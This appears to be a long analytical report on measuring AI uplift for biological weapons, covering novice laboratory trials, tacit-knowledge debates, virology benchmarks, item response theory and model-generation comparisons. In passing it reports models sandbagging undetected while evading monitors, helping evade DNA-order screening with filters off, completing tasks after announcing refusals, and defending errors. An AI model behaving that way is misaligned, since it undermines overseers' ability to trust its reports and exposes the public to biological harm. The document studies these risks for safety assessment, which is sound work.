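Deciding what to do after an experiment is harder still. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a different test from the LAB-Bench benchmark, uses 20 decisions from the records of drug discovery and genomics laboratories. It gives AI agents the evidence available at the time and compares each agent's proposed next step with the laboratory's actual decision, using 20 to 22 criteria per task. The best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but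 rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that the agents had the necessary knowledge but had not applied it. A user who knows enough to give such a hint will get much more from the same model than one who does not.

2026 models give better advice on a problem that many of the trial's participants could not solve, but their advice on whole projects is still unreliable. Whether the improvement leads to more successes in a laboratory is unknown, because no trial in which novices do laboratory work with 2026 models appears to have published results by early December 2026. One is under way or recently finished. *Active Site*, a page where the research training programme MATS advertises projects for new researchers, mentions a 2026 study of novice uplift that will provide chat logs, weekly notebook entries, surveys and results for each task. One proposed project would combine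 the old and new data to predict how participants would have done with a different model, then check the predictions against real results. If that works, it would directly answer whether better models lead to more laboratory successes, which the recount cannot do.

### How strong a barrier is tacit knowledge?

Long before language models existed, people who studied biological weapons disagreed about how much protection the need for tacit knowledge gives. Their disagreement matters here because that need is the main reason to think a null result might last.

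Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) uses the history of state and terrorist weapons programmes to argue that there is a strong barrier. Several programmes had money, materials and scientific documents, and still made slow progress or failed. In the book's account, the work depended on know-how that specialists had built up together over years and that did not transfer easily to new people or places. Secrecy and bad management made this worse. On this view, a better source of written instructions removes only a lesser obstacle.

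In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, 2025), Brent and McKelvey argue that safety assessments which rely on tacit knowledge are flawed and may create a false sense of security. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, and to past efforts to write down every step of producing a virus. From these cases they identify what makes a technical project succeed and argue that a language model can put it into words. They questioned three models from 2024, report that all three gave accurate guidance for producing a known virus, and conclude that models can already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon.

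There is little evidence for that last step. One bomb-maker's success shows that it can be done, but not how many others tried and failed, and chemistry may tolerate more mistakes than work with living cells. Nobody tested the instructions from the dialogues in a laboratory. The trial a year later gave novices newer models, and many novices still produced plans that could not work.

The two results may be compatible, however. The dialogues show what a molecular biologist like Brent can get out of a model, whereas the trial shows what 77 beginners got. Someone who knows the subject asks precise questions and notices when an answer has gone wrong.

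*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, written by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak for SecureBio (October 2026), makes a more careful version of the argument. They object that people use "tacit knowledge" to mean very different things, including muscle memory, knowledge that exists only in a team that works well together, and expert judgement that a specialist could write down but usually has not. They think it is more useful to ask how long each skill takes to learn. They estimate that a beginner needs days to learn basic manual techniques with supervision, or weeks without it. Learning to run a whole procedure in the right order, or to recognise common failures, takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a procedure to new conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years.

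They accept that the need for expert judgement is a real barrier, but claim that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, which many people have. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and 7,500 students a year, some still at school, take part in iGEM, a competition in engineering biological systems. Training materials are easy to find, and many procedures tolerate a fair amount of error.

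Much of the disagreement is about which skills an attack would require. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studied whole weapons programmes, where people had to solve problems that no manual covered, while Jia and colleagues write about laboratory procedures that others have already documented. Both can be right. The threat then depends on whether an attacker could complete every step without meeting a problem that takes years of experience to solve. If even one step needs that kind of judgement, thousands of students being able to do the other steps is not much of a threat. Students in a competition also usually have teachers to ask.

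The Active Site trial provides some evidence for both sides. More than half of the novices with only the internet managed to grow human cells within eight weeks, with no teacher. Hong and colleagues say this challenges the assumption that the task's tacit element would make it hard. This result fits the SecureBio timetable well. But few of these novices produced the harmless virus or finished all the core tasks, even in a fully equipped laboratory. Eight weeks of four-hour sessions is at the short end of "weeks to months", so a longer trial might have produced many more successes or shown that people get stuck at the same places however long they have.

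Participants' opinions of the models fit the idea that demonstration teaches some things better than text. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single AI model. Between weeks two and eight, participants with AI models came to think less of the models' help, while those without them became more convinced that they were missing something. Both groups reported similar frustration and effort, so the AI users were probably disappointed with the models and not just with the difficulty of the work.

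How much of the barrier remains as models improve depends on the kind of tacit knowledge behind it. A language model can learn judgement that experts could write down, and troubleshooting benchmarks such as VCT test for it. Muscle memory takes practice, but a model that can diagnose a failed experiment from a photograph would shorten the practice a person needs. Developers are now measuring this ability. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduces 100 routine tasks in which models interpret raw laboratory data. OpenAI built them because older benchmarks used charts and images selected for scientific papers, while everyday work often involves ambiguous images and conflicting observations.

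Machines could also do the manual work. In one experiment in *ABC-Bench* (2026), a language model wrote the control programs for a laboratory robot, which then assembled DNA. All three runs succeeded. When a program contained an error, people showed the model the error message, and it consistently fixed the problem on the first try. Three runs are very few, since a method that works half the time would succeed three times in a row one time in eight. An attacker would also need a robot and materials. But the result does mean that a lack of manual skill could stop being a barrier even if people don't become more skilled.

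AI still seems to help least with the physical part of biology, even for professionals. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (September 2026), Hall reports on a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

### How well people used the models

The trial's four-hour course in using language models covered good prompting, images, documents and how to deal with false answers. Its exercises were general and used no examples from the study's own tasks. The AI group then used the models steadily, sending an average of 23 prompts a day. But individual use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), and 40% of the group never uploaded an image. This is surprising for laboratory work, because a photograph of cells under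 a microscope or of an unfamiliar machine often shows what a beginner cannot describe.

Hong and colleagues found that neither the amount of text people exchanged with the models nor the number of images they uploaded predicted success at growing cells.

This finding is itself a weak null result. The odds ratio for the amount of use was 1.39, with a 95% interval from 0.71 to 2.73, so the data are compatible with a substantial benefit from heavier use as well as with none. People who are struggling also tend to ask more questions, which could hide a benefit. Because so few people succeeded at the later tasks, the researchers could test the link only for growing cells, where a simple question already got usable instructions. Skilful prompting probably mattered more for the DNA task. The finding does count against the idea that the novices would have succeeded if they had used the models more.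 It doesn't show whether using them differently would have helped, and Hong and colleagues suspect that doing so takes more skill than people can learn in four hours.

Research on computer-based tasks gives better evidence that people fail to use much of what a model can do. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues tested novices on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the sets also had scores from experts who had used the internet but no AI, and novices with models beat the experts on three of them. The models included o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were also available in the Active Site trial, so models of a similar generation had a large effect on computer tasks but no clear effect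 in the laboratory.

The critique *Novice Uplift?* points out that novices scored only about 5% correct without models and 17% with them, so a fourfold improvement still left them wrong most of the time. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Some of the novices had experience testing language models or writing prompts, which most beginners would not have. However, on one long task the researchers gave participants the key scientific paper, which reduced the models' advantage because people without AI did not have to find it.

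The models working alone often did better than the novices who used them. On the question sets, the researchers tested the models by giving them each question without worked examples, so a novice could often have scored higher by pasting the question into a good model and copying the answer. Some novices presumably asked a worse question, chose a weaker model or rejected a correct answer.

The gap between what the model can do and what people get from it could close without a new model. People could learn to trust good answers more, a company could build a better interface, or agents could take over more of the work and leave fewer decisions to the user. On a written test, the difference between the model's own score and its users' scores gives a rough idea of how much room there is for improvement.

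The size of the gap is much harder to estimate in a laboratory. Benchmark questions are written in technical language by experts who know what information matters, while a novice with a cloudy flask has to work out what to ask. Hong and colleagues make this point about the benchmarks that developers use, whose scores people read as if they predicted what a beginner could do. Deferring to the model is also a poor strategy when the model is wrong. Copying its answer would often have been the best policy on Zhang's tasks, but on the trial's DNA task in mid-2025 it would have led many people to the wrong pieces.

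### Whether novices are the right people to test

Some critics therefore argue that the trial tested the wrong people. Someone with partial training can already ask a precise question, recognise a bad answer and do the routine laboratory work, so a model that fills one specific gap may be enough. The critics expect trained people to benefit first, so by the time a trial detects uplift among novices, trained people will have had it for a while. If they are right, a developer that waits for novices to succeed before adding safeguards would add them late.

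The history of biological attacks partly supports this. People with graduate training ran the biological programme of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo underground in 1995. The FBI concluded that a senior scientist at an American army biodefence laboratory carried out the anthrax letter attacks of 2001. But Aum Shinrikyo's attempted biological attacks failed, and that failure is a standard example of how much know-how such a project needs.

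The strongest reason for testing novices is that they far outnumber specialists. If one person in a million would attempt an attack given the ability, a country of 300 million people would have about 300 would-be attackers. If 200,000 of its people had biology PhDs, on average only 0.2 of those attackers would have one. The two groups would then pose the same danger even if an attacker without a PhD were only about 1/1,500 as likely to succeed as one with a PhD. This crudely assumes that training makes no difference to intent, but the imbalance is so large that small errors in that assumption hardly matter.

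Most of the people an assessor should worry about probably fall between these extremes. Half of the trial's novices came from biological subjects, so even they were not a cross-section of the public. A graduate with a year or two of laboratory work would be only a little more experienced. There are far more such graduates than PhDs, they have the manual skills that take weeks or months to learn, and they are more likely than novices to notice the kind of error *BenchBench-Cloning* found in otherwise convincing plans. Companies have tested trained biologists on written plans, but the two public laboratory trials, at Los Alamos and Active Site, used beginners.

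Trained people differ so much that, with small groups, chance could easily put more of the stronger people on one side. A researcher three years out of a doctorate and a professor with twenty years in virology are both experts. A crossover design avoids this problem by comparing each person with themselves. Everyone does one task with a model and a similar task without it, and half of them start with the model. Zhang and colleagues had their ten participants without a scientific background alternate in this way on the written tasks. This would be more difficult in a laboratory, because the two tasks would have to be equally hard and people would carry over what they had learned from one to the other. Because trained biologists would complete many tasks without any help, it would be more useful to measure how much time or how many failed attempts the model saved them, and a crossover design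 would suit that measure.

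## Comparing one model generation with the next

Developers have since replaced all the models used in the Active Site trial with newer ones. The trial's result may still hold, because the new models might differ too little to change it, or differ in ways unrelated to why the novices failed. To find out, an assessor needs measurements of the old and new models under similar conditions. Many scores have been published, but few allow this comparison.

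### The Virology Capabilities Test since 2025

VCT has one of the most useful records because SecureBio has kept running it on new models. The full version has 322 questions about practical virology, many with images. In SecureBio's recommended format, each question lists several possible answers, and a model gets credit only if it selects all the correct ones. Guessing rarely succeeds under this rule, which helps explain why experts average only about 22%.

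Cai of SecureBio reported in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (2025) that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, matched the median virologist. OpenAI's o3 answered 43.8% of the test's questions correctly and outscored 94% of the experts, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. Some later models scored no higher. TakeoverBench's web page *Biological weapons development*, which tracks scores on this test, lists 43% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

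Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the first model to outscore every expert who had taken the test, and GPT-5.5 was the second. SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and measured 52.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54% in June, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. The newest score is from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, published on 2 December 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61%, roughly three points more than GPT-6 Astra, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored about the same.

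| Model | Released or tested | VCT score |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 (before release) | April 2026 | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | about 54% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about 58% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | about 61% |

The comparison with experts can no longer show progress because models have already outscored all of them. The raw score can still show it, and rose by about 17 points between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, or a little under one point a month.

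The all-or-nothing scoring makes it hard to say how much better the models have become at virology. Suppose that every question had five statements and that a model judged each one independently. A model that judged 85% of the statements correctly would get 44% of the questions fully right (0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44). To get 61% of the questions right, it would have to judge about 90.5% of the statements correctly. The experts' score of 22% would correspond to judging 74% of the statements correctly. These figures are only an illustration, because real questions vary in length and their statements are related, but they show how a moderate improvement in judgement can produce a large rise in the score.

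Small differences between models also need careful interpretation. SecureBio gives GPT-5.5's score as 52.0% plus or minus 0.3%. A margin that narrow can only reflect how much the score varies when the model answers the same questions again. If the 322 questions are a sample of all the practical questions a virologist might face, the 95% margin is more like 5 points. The comparison is more precise when two models answer the same questions, but a three-point difference is still only about ten questions.

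### Why passing a test does not reverse its meaning

A benchmark is most useful for safety while models fail it. If an attacker would need to troubleshoot experiments, and a model cannot answer troubleshooting questions even when testers have tried hard to get its best performance, then the model will not supply that skill. That is a good argument that the model would not enable an attack. When a later model passes, this argument no longer applies, but the pass does not show that the model would enable an attack. Troubleshooting is one requirement among many, and the benchmark does not test the others, including the laboratory work itself.

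When a model passes the test, the conclusion should change from "no" to "we no longer know from this test", because the evidence for "no" is gone. Anthropic reasoned this way in May 2025. As Ho and Berg quote it, the company added protections to Claude Opus 4 because "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". ASL-3 is Anthropic's name for its stricter level of safeguards. Anthropic did not say that it had shown the model to be dangerous.

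A saturated benchmark can't be used to compare one model generation with the next. Two of the three public benchmarks that Ho and Berg found most often in companies' reports were largely saturated by June 2025, with VCT the exception. If two models both score 97%, most of the questions they miss may have faulty answer keys, in which case a much better third model would score 97% too.

Agent tasks can saturate just as quickly. For the three tasks in *ABC-Bench*, paid biologists with PhDs or similar experience worked without AI for up to five hours per task and averaged between 20% and 33%, depending on the task. All eight models beat the median expert on all three. On the task of programming a laboratory robot, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had perfect scores in all ten runs. A future model cannot score higher, so this task cannot show that a new model is better than those two, although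 it can still show that a cheaper or smaller model has caught up.

The comparison with human experts is also weaker than it looks. Only 9 to 13 experts completed each task. The tasks required both biology and programming, and many of the experts' errors were programming errors. A model that beats them combines two skills that few people combine, but a team of one biologist and one programmer might have done much better than the experts did.

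### Item response theory

An average score treats all questions alike. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, treats them separately. It estimates how able each test-taker is and how hard each question is, using the same table of right and wrong answers for both. In a common version, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

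Here θ (theta) is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty on the same scale, and a is the question's discrimination, or how sharply the chance of success, P, rises as ability passes difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and P is 50%.

With a = 1, a hard question (b = 2) and an easy one (b = −2) behave very differently as models improve:

| Ability θ | Hard question (b = 2) | Easy question (b = −2) |
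|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 88% |
| 2 | 50% | 98% |
| 4 | 88% | nearly 100% |

The step from θ = 2 to θ = 4 is as large as the step before it, but the model's success rate on the easy question barely changes. A benchmark with 90 such easy questions and 10 hard ones would have an average score of 80% at θ = 0, 93% at θ = 2 and 99% at θ = 4. Someone who looked only at the averages would see a gain of 13 points followed by a gain of 6 and might conclude that progress was slowing. But between θ = 2 and θ = 4, the model's success rate on the hard questions rose from 50% to nearly 90%.

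Statisticians measure how much information a question gives about a test-taker as a² × P × (1 − P), which is largest when P is 50%. For a model at θ = 4, the hard question in the table gives about 40 times as much information as the easy one. A tester can therefore drop most of the questions in a saturated benchmark and lose almost no information. The method can also compare models that answered different sets of questions, if enough questions or models overlap to place both sets on one scale.

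In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues at RAND (2026) applied this method to biology benchmarks to see what the data can show about new AI capabilities. They found that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative, but some still distinguish the leading models from one another. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks, which the researchers consider relevant to real risks.

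This finding is a reason to doubt that models' progress in biology has levelled off just because their scores on familiar benchmarks have. It is weaker evidence about danger, because Ellison and colleagues describe the difficult tasks as "theorized" to be relevant to real-world risks, and item response theory cannot test whether they are. It can show that a question is hard for models, but the question may be hard because it requires rare and dangerous know-how, includes a blurry photograph, or is confusingly worded.

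The ability scale also has no natural zero. Adding 10 to every θ and every b would leave all the predictions unchanged, so no value of θ by itself marks the point at which a model becomes dangerous. Connecting the scale to real-world outcomes requires other evidence, such as an uplift study. The formula also assumes that one number describes a model's ability. This seems doubtful for recent models, because a single θ can't represent improvement in some areas and decline in others. According to SecureBio, GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on VCT and on a test about human pathogens, but lower on a test of general molecular biology methods and on World-Class Biology, a set of 96 questions about knowledge that only a handful of specialists have.

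### What spoils a comparison

Refusals cause the most trouble in these comparisons. If a model refuses 35 of 100 questions and answers 45 of the remaining 65 correctly, it scores 45% if refusals count as failures and 69% if they are left out. The first figure understates what the model knows, and the second may overstate it because the refused questions are likely to be the most sensitive, which may also be the hardest. On SecureBio's human pathogen test, GPT-5.5 scored 64.7% and refused almost nothing. The only models that did better on the questions they answered were GPT-5.4, which refused 35% of the test, and Claude Opus 4, which refused over 90%. Opus 4 answered so few questions that its ranking has little value.

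Refusals can make a newer model look less capable than an older one. In *ABC-Bench*, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every attempt at one task, while the older Claude Sonnet 4 refused none. Scoring these refusals as zero would have made Sonnet 4.6 appear to have lost an ability that Sonnet 4 had. A refusal also does not always mean that the model gave no help. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 sometimes announced a refusal and then completed part or all of the task.

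Scores also depend on tools and settings. GPT-5.6 Sol's 54% on VCT is its score without Codex, OpenAI's software for running the model as an agent, but SecureBio's charts also show scores with it. In April 2026, SecureBio reported that GPT-5.5 scored 53.2% on World-Class Biology. Two months later, it reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 68%, about nine points above GPT-5.5, which implies a score of about 59% for GPT-5.5. The two GPT-5.5 scores differ by about six points, twice the gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on VCT. The April test used a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, so the model or the settings may have changed. Refusals cannot fully explain the difference, because GPT-5.5 refused 4.9% of the questions in April, and excluding those would raise its score to at most 56%.

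Developers give similar warnings about their own figures. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report published with the model, OpenAI notes that its scores for older models may come from later versions of those models. For one set of safety tests, it adds that readers should generally not compare the new scores with those in earlier system cards, because the policies, graders and data have changed. OpenAI also corrected some of the card's medical scores 19 days after publication because it had set up the tests wrongly. An assessor comparing two generations should therefore look for a table of results from one tester who ran both models in the same way, rather than take one number from each of two reports.

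Scores reported under the same benchmark name may not be comparable. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a VCT result for a new model called Beam, but only for the 107 questions without images. It describes the full benchmark as having 279 questions, while SecureBio's full version has 322. The report warns readers not to treat the result as a score on the complete test, but that warning would be lost if someone copied the result into a table beside GPT-6.2 Astra's 61%.

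Leaked questions are harder to detect. If a benchmark's questions and answers get into a model's training data, the model may memorize the answers and score higher without being more capable. Models can also learn to exploit patterns in how people write questions, such as the longest option usually being correct. SecureBio has made a second version of VCT that is more resistant to such shortcuts, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both versions. This suggests that the shortcuts the new version removes had not inflated the model's score much.

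The best protection against memorised answers is to test models on unpublished results. During SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5, one expert gave the model a set of samples and a research aim and asked it to propose a series of experiments. Its proposals largely matched a follow-up study that researchers had already done but not published. It then interpreted two figures from that study correctly. This is only one example, but the model could hardly have memorised an unpublished study.

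A newer concern is that a model may recognise a test and deliberately perform below its ability. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra could do this without being noticed in experiments where testers pushed it to evade its monitors. No one has shown that a model did this on a biology test. But testers can no longer assume that a well-prompted model is doing its best, so a small drop in performance from one generation to the next is now slightly harder to interpret.

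### Uplift trials in Anthropic's system cards

Uplift trials come closer to measuring the real concern than benchmarks do, so a series of trials, one for each model, would be more valuable than any series of benchmark scores. Anthropic has run several trials, but their designs have changed too much for the trials to form a series.

In a May 2025 test of Claude Opus 4, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, some with the model and some with only the internet. The internet group scored 25% on average, and the group with Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high. Anthropic's threshold for significant additional risk was five times the internet group's average. This puzzled Ho and Berg, because five times 25% is 125%. If scores could not exceed 100%, even a perfect plan would have scored only four times the internet group's average, and no model could have reached the threshold.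 Anthropic had published neither the range of possible scores nor the marking scheme, so outsiders could not tell whether the threshold was reachable.

By the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it was more concerned about models helping people who already had expertise. In its expert trial, participants wrote detailed virology protocols, and graders scored them and counted critical errors, meaning mistakes that would make the work fail. Participants using Opus 4.5 scored substantially higher and made fewer critical errors than those using earlier models, but their protocols still contained critical errors.

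The Opus 4.5 trial supports a claim about progress because it compared people using different models on the same task. Comparing the Opus 4 result with the Opus 4.5 result does not support such a claim, because the participants, task and marking all changed. The crop disease exercise for Claude Mythos 5.1 had no control group, so its result does not belong on the same scale.

Ratios would mislead even if the task stayed the same. Suppose people with a model score 60% one year and 80% the next, while people with the internet score 25% and then 40%, perhaps because search engines have improved. The uplift ratio falls from 2.4 to 2, although people with the model now write much better plans and the gap grows from 35 to 40 percentage points. A reader who saw only the ratios would think the newer model was less worrying.

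Researchers could address this by including the old model in the new trial. They would randomly assign people to use the internet alone, the old model or the new model, and test all three groups at the same time with the same marking scheme. Other changes since the earlier trial would then not affect the comparison between the models. This design requires more participants, and the developer has to keep a version of the old model without safeguards available for testing.

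### What the newest models can and cannot do

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) separates biology tests for its High threshold from tests for its Critical threshold. High roughly means that a model could help people with little training to make known biological threats. Critical means that it could help experts to create new and highly dangerous ones, or carry out the whole process without people. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as High. Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews system cards, reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that the model did slightly worse than its predecessor on the High tests and made small net progress on the Critical ones. Mowshowitz doubts that the model is Critical, but is not confident of this.

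The card also includes several new tests, which Turner quotes in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). In Bio-Probe, the model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis and estimates the probability that the experiment will support it. OpenAI collected 21 results that seven academics had not yet shared publicly, which avoids leaked answers. But with only 21 results, a difference of 10 or even 20 percentage points between two models could easily be chance. In EUREKA-Bench, the model has to invent new methods for prediction problems in computational biology, and OpenAI scores each method's accuracy and novelty separately.

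Another test, by Sequitur Research, simulates several weeks of laboratory work. The model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms by designing the experiment, operating instruments, recovering from mistakes and interpreting the data, with no guidance after the start. OpenAI writes that it does not yet have a threshold for a worrying result, so the first run is of limited use for judging GPT-6.2 Astra. The test will be most useful when OpenAI repeats it on a later model.

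OpenAI also invited two leading experts in pandemic science to look for dangerous ideas using a version of the model without safeguards. They gave it short, open-ended prompts, like those an attacker without specialised knowledge might use at an early stage. They concluded that the model was weak at this and "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into new threats. This is reassuring about vague requests, but less so about experts who supply the ideas themselves. SecureBio's specialists found that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol gave experts meaningful help on sensitive tasks, although its limited judgement meant it still needed human input.

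Models showed a similar weakness on other tests. In *ABC-Bench*, they did best where published methods existed and worst on the one task that required them to devise their own method. According to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that leading models had exceeded its expert benchmark on open-ended biology questions but still struggled to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, from start to finish. The same article reports that the institute cautioned against assuming that results from controlled tests carry over to real work. The leading models of October 2026 still had trouble with complete plans in *BenchBench-Cloning*. The institute's test and *BenchBench-Cloning* are different, so comparing them cannot show how much models improved in the meantime, but the results suggest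 that answering questions well and completing a design are separate abilities, and that the second has lagged behind.

Models may also defend their mistakes. In one conversation with a SecureBio expert, GPT-5.5 drew an unsupported conclusion from a scientific paper. It defended the conclusion when the expert asked further questions, and stopped only when the expert pointed out the error.

### How much difference is enough

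If an old result is explained by something the earlier model couldn't do, and the new model can do it, the conclusion drawn from that result needs to be re-examined. A higher average score is a reason to check whether the new model can. Rodriguez and colleagues got better advice from a 2026 model on the Active Site trial's DNA task, which is a direct reason to stop relying on the trial's result for that task. The rise in VCT scores from 44% to 61% is also a reason, but a weak one by itself, because novices in the trial already had access to o3, which had outscored nearly all the experts.

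Assessors should compare each new model with the one the original study tested. Since GPT-5.5, each new OpenAI model in the table has scored only two to four points higher on VCT than the one before, and SecureBio saw no "distinct step change" in the biological abilities of GPT-6.2 Astra. Someone who compared each model only with its predecessor could conclude every time that nothing important had changed. But between April and November 2026 these small gains added up to about nine points, more than the gain from o3 to GPT-5.5 in the preceding year.

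Abilities and safeguards can change independently, so a conclusion about one may still hold when a conclusion about the other does not. SecureBio tested models on evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on their orders. Without safeguards, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 69.8%, slightly below GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%, which gave no reason to revise conclusions about ability. With all production safeguards in place, GPT-6.2 Astra refused every request. But when SecureBio switched off only the external filters, an early version of the model refused 2.1% of requests, whereas earlier models tested in that way had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request.

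### A conclusion overtaken: AI-designed viruses

In March 2025 a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, published *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*. The committee judged that the AI tools available at the time could design simpler things, such as individual proteins, but that none could design a new virus from scratch. One reason was a lack of suitable training data.

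Six months later, King and colleagues at the Arc Institute and Stanford University released *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* (2025). They took models trained on DNA sequences, much as chatbots are trained on text, and trained them further on a family of small, well-studied bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. The models then generated complete genomes. The team made and tested about 300 of them in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses, some of which outgrew the natural virus used as the template.

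If the committee's judgement means that no AI tool can write a complete, working viral genome, it was out of date within six months, because one working example refutes a claim that something cannot be done. A null result such as Active Site's concerns an average effect, so a single successful novice would not refute it.

Part of the judgement still holds if it is read more strictly. The team started from a known virus and its relatives, so it is debatable whether the new genomes count as designs from scratch. Bacteriophages do not infect people, and the one chosen has a very small genome. The developers had excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from the models' original training data. About 95% of the designs failed, and it took a skilled laboratory to find the ones that worked. The experiment did not show that a beginner with a chatbot could do any of this, or that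 AI can design a virus that spreads between people. Data on how genetic changes affect transmission and disease would matter a great deal for designing such a virus.

Anyone who still cites the committee should therefore say which claim they mean. The claim that AI cannot design a working virus is false. These bacteriophages did not disprove the claim that no one has shown AI can design a new human virus from scratch, but anyone repeating it would have to check the research published since.

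## Projecting what the next generation will be able to do

Making a virus takes many laboratory steps, and one failed step can ruin the whole attempt. Gradual improvements in AI can therefore take users from almost no successes to many within one or two model generations.

Suppose that a project has ten steps and that a person using a model has probability p of getting each one right, regardless of how the other steps went. The chance of finishing is then p^10. The last column shows how many people would finish in a group of 77, the size of the AI group in the Active Site trial.

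| Success at each step | Success at all ten | Expected finishers among 77 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% | 0.5 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 2 |
| 80% | 11% | 8 |
| 90% | 35% | 27 |

If participants have a 60% chance of completing each step, there is a 63% chance that nobody finishes. Raising the rate to 70% adds one or two finishers, which a trial could easily miss. Raising it to 80% adds six more, and raising it to 90% adds about another 19. Researchers who recorded success at each step could have detected the first improvement, because they would have far more results per person than a single pass or fail.

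### A ceiling set by manual skill

Better advice may not help with every step. If two of the ten steps depend on manual skill and stay at 50% success whatever the model recommends, the chance of finishing is 0.5 × 0.5 × p^8, where p is the success rate at each of the other eight. That chance cannot exceed 25%, even with perfect advice. With p at 80%, the chance is 4%, compared with 11% if all ten steps had an 80% success rate.

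This ceiling delays the rise but does not prevent it. With perfect advice, about 19 of 77 people would still finish, nearly five times as many as in the trial's AI group. Manual skill would keep success rare only if people were very bad at the manual steps. For example, two steps with a 20% success rate each would cap overall success at 4%. An assessor who expects a null result to last because of manual skill therefore needs an estimate of how often people fail at the manual steps when their plan is sound, not just the claim that laboratory work is hard.

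The calculation so far assumes one attempt at each step. Hong and colleagues allowed unlimited attempts, and people who succeeded at growing cells needed a median of four attempts in the internet group and three in the AI group. If someone can try a step with a 50% success rate three times, their chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. With two such steps, the overall chance of success would be at most 77%, compared with 25% if each step allowed only one attempt.

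Retrying helps most when people know what went wrong. If a project has ten steps, each with a 60% chance of success, a person who can only repeat the whole project once has about a 1.2% chance of finishing. If they notice each failure immediately and can repeat that step once, the chance is 17%. A model that is good at diagnosing failures could therefore help more than one that writes better instructions. Models still have trouble with this kind of reasoning. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI systems can design experiments in simulations of real laboratories, and the strongest model averages below 50 points out of 100. Claude Opus 5.5's most common experimental error was to accept an explanation without a test that could distinguish it from the alternatives. Retrying doesn't help if every attempt repeats the same mistake, as when a participant keeps using the wrong pieces of DNA.

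### What the laboratory results favour

In practice, the steps are not independent, because a careful person tends to be careful throughout. Hong and colleagues allowed for this when they planned the trial. Their pilot simulations gave the internet group success rates of 53%, 58.5% and 42% on the three core tasks, which multiply to 13%. They assumed a moderate correlation between growing cells and producing the virus, which raised the expected completion rate to 18.8%. For the AI group, the same assumption raised the rate from 31% to 40.4%.

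The actual results were even more clustered. Multiplying each group's success rates on the three tasks predicts two or three finishers in the whole trial, but there were nine. Participants had to succeed with the cells before they could start on the virus, and allowing for that rule raises the prediction to about four. The rest of the difference may be due to chance or to some participants being better at everything. Some evidence supports the second explanation. Statistical models that gave each participant their own skill level predicted the results better than models that treated everyone alike, and participants who scored higher on a nonverbal reasoning test were more likely to succeed with the cells.

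Because people differ in ability, the share who finish starts rising earlier and rises less steeply. Suppose that average success per step is still 60%, but one person in ten succeeds at 90% of steps and the others at about 57%. Then 3.8% of people finish, compared with 0.6% if everyone is the same. If a better model halves everybody's failure rate, the share rises to 14%, which is less than a fourfold increase, whereas it would rise eighteenfold if everyone were the same. The simple calculation, which treats people as identical, therefore exaggerates how suddenly success would appear.

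The laboratory evidence suggests that the steps are correlated and that manual work is a substantial barrier, though not a fixed one. If the success rate on the DNA task among people with a workable plan stayed at 41%, the upper estimate from Rodriguez and colleagues, even perfect advice could not raise the overall success rate above 41%. But that rate can probably change, because the AI group needed fewer attempts to grow cells, which shows that advice can also help with manual work. Jia and colleagues also argue that beginners can learn the basic techniques in days or weeks.

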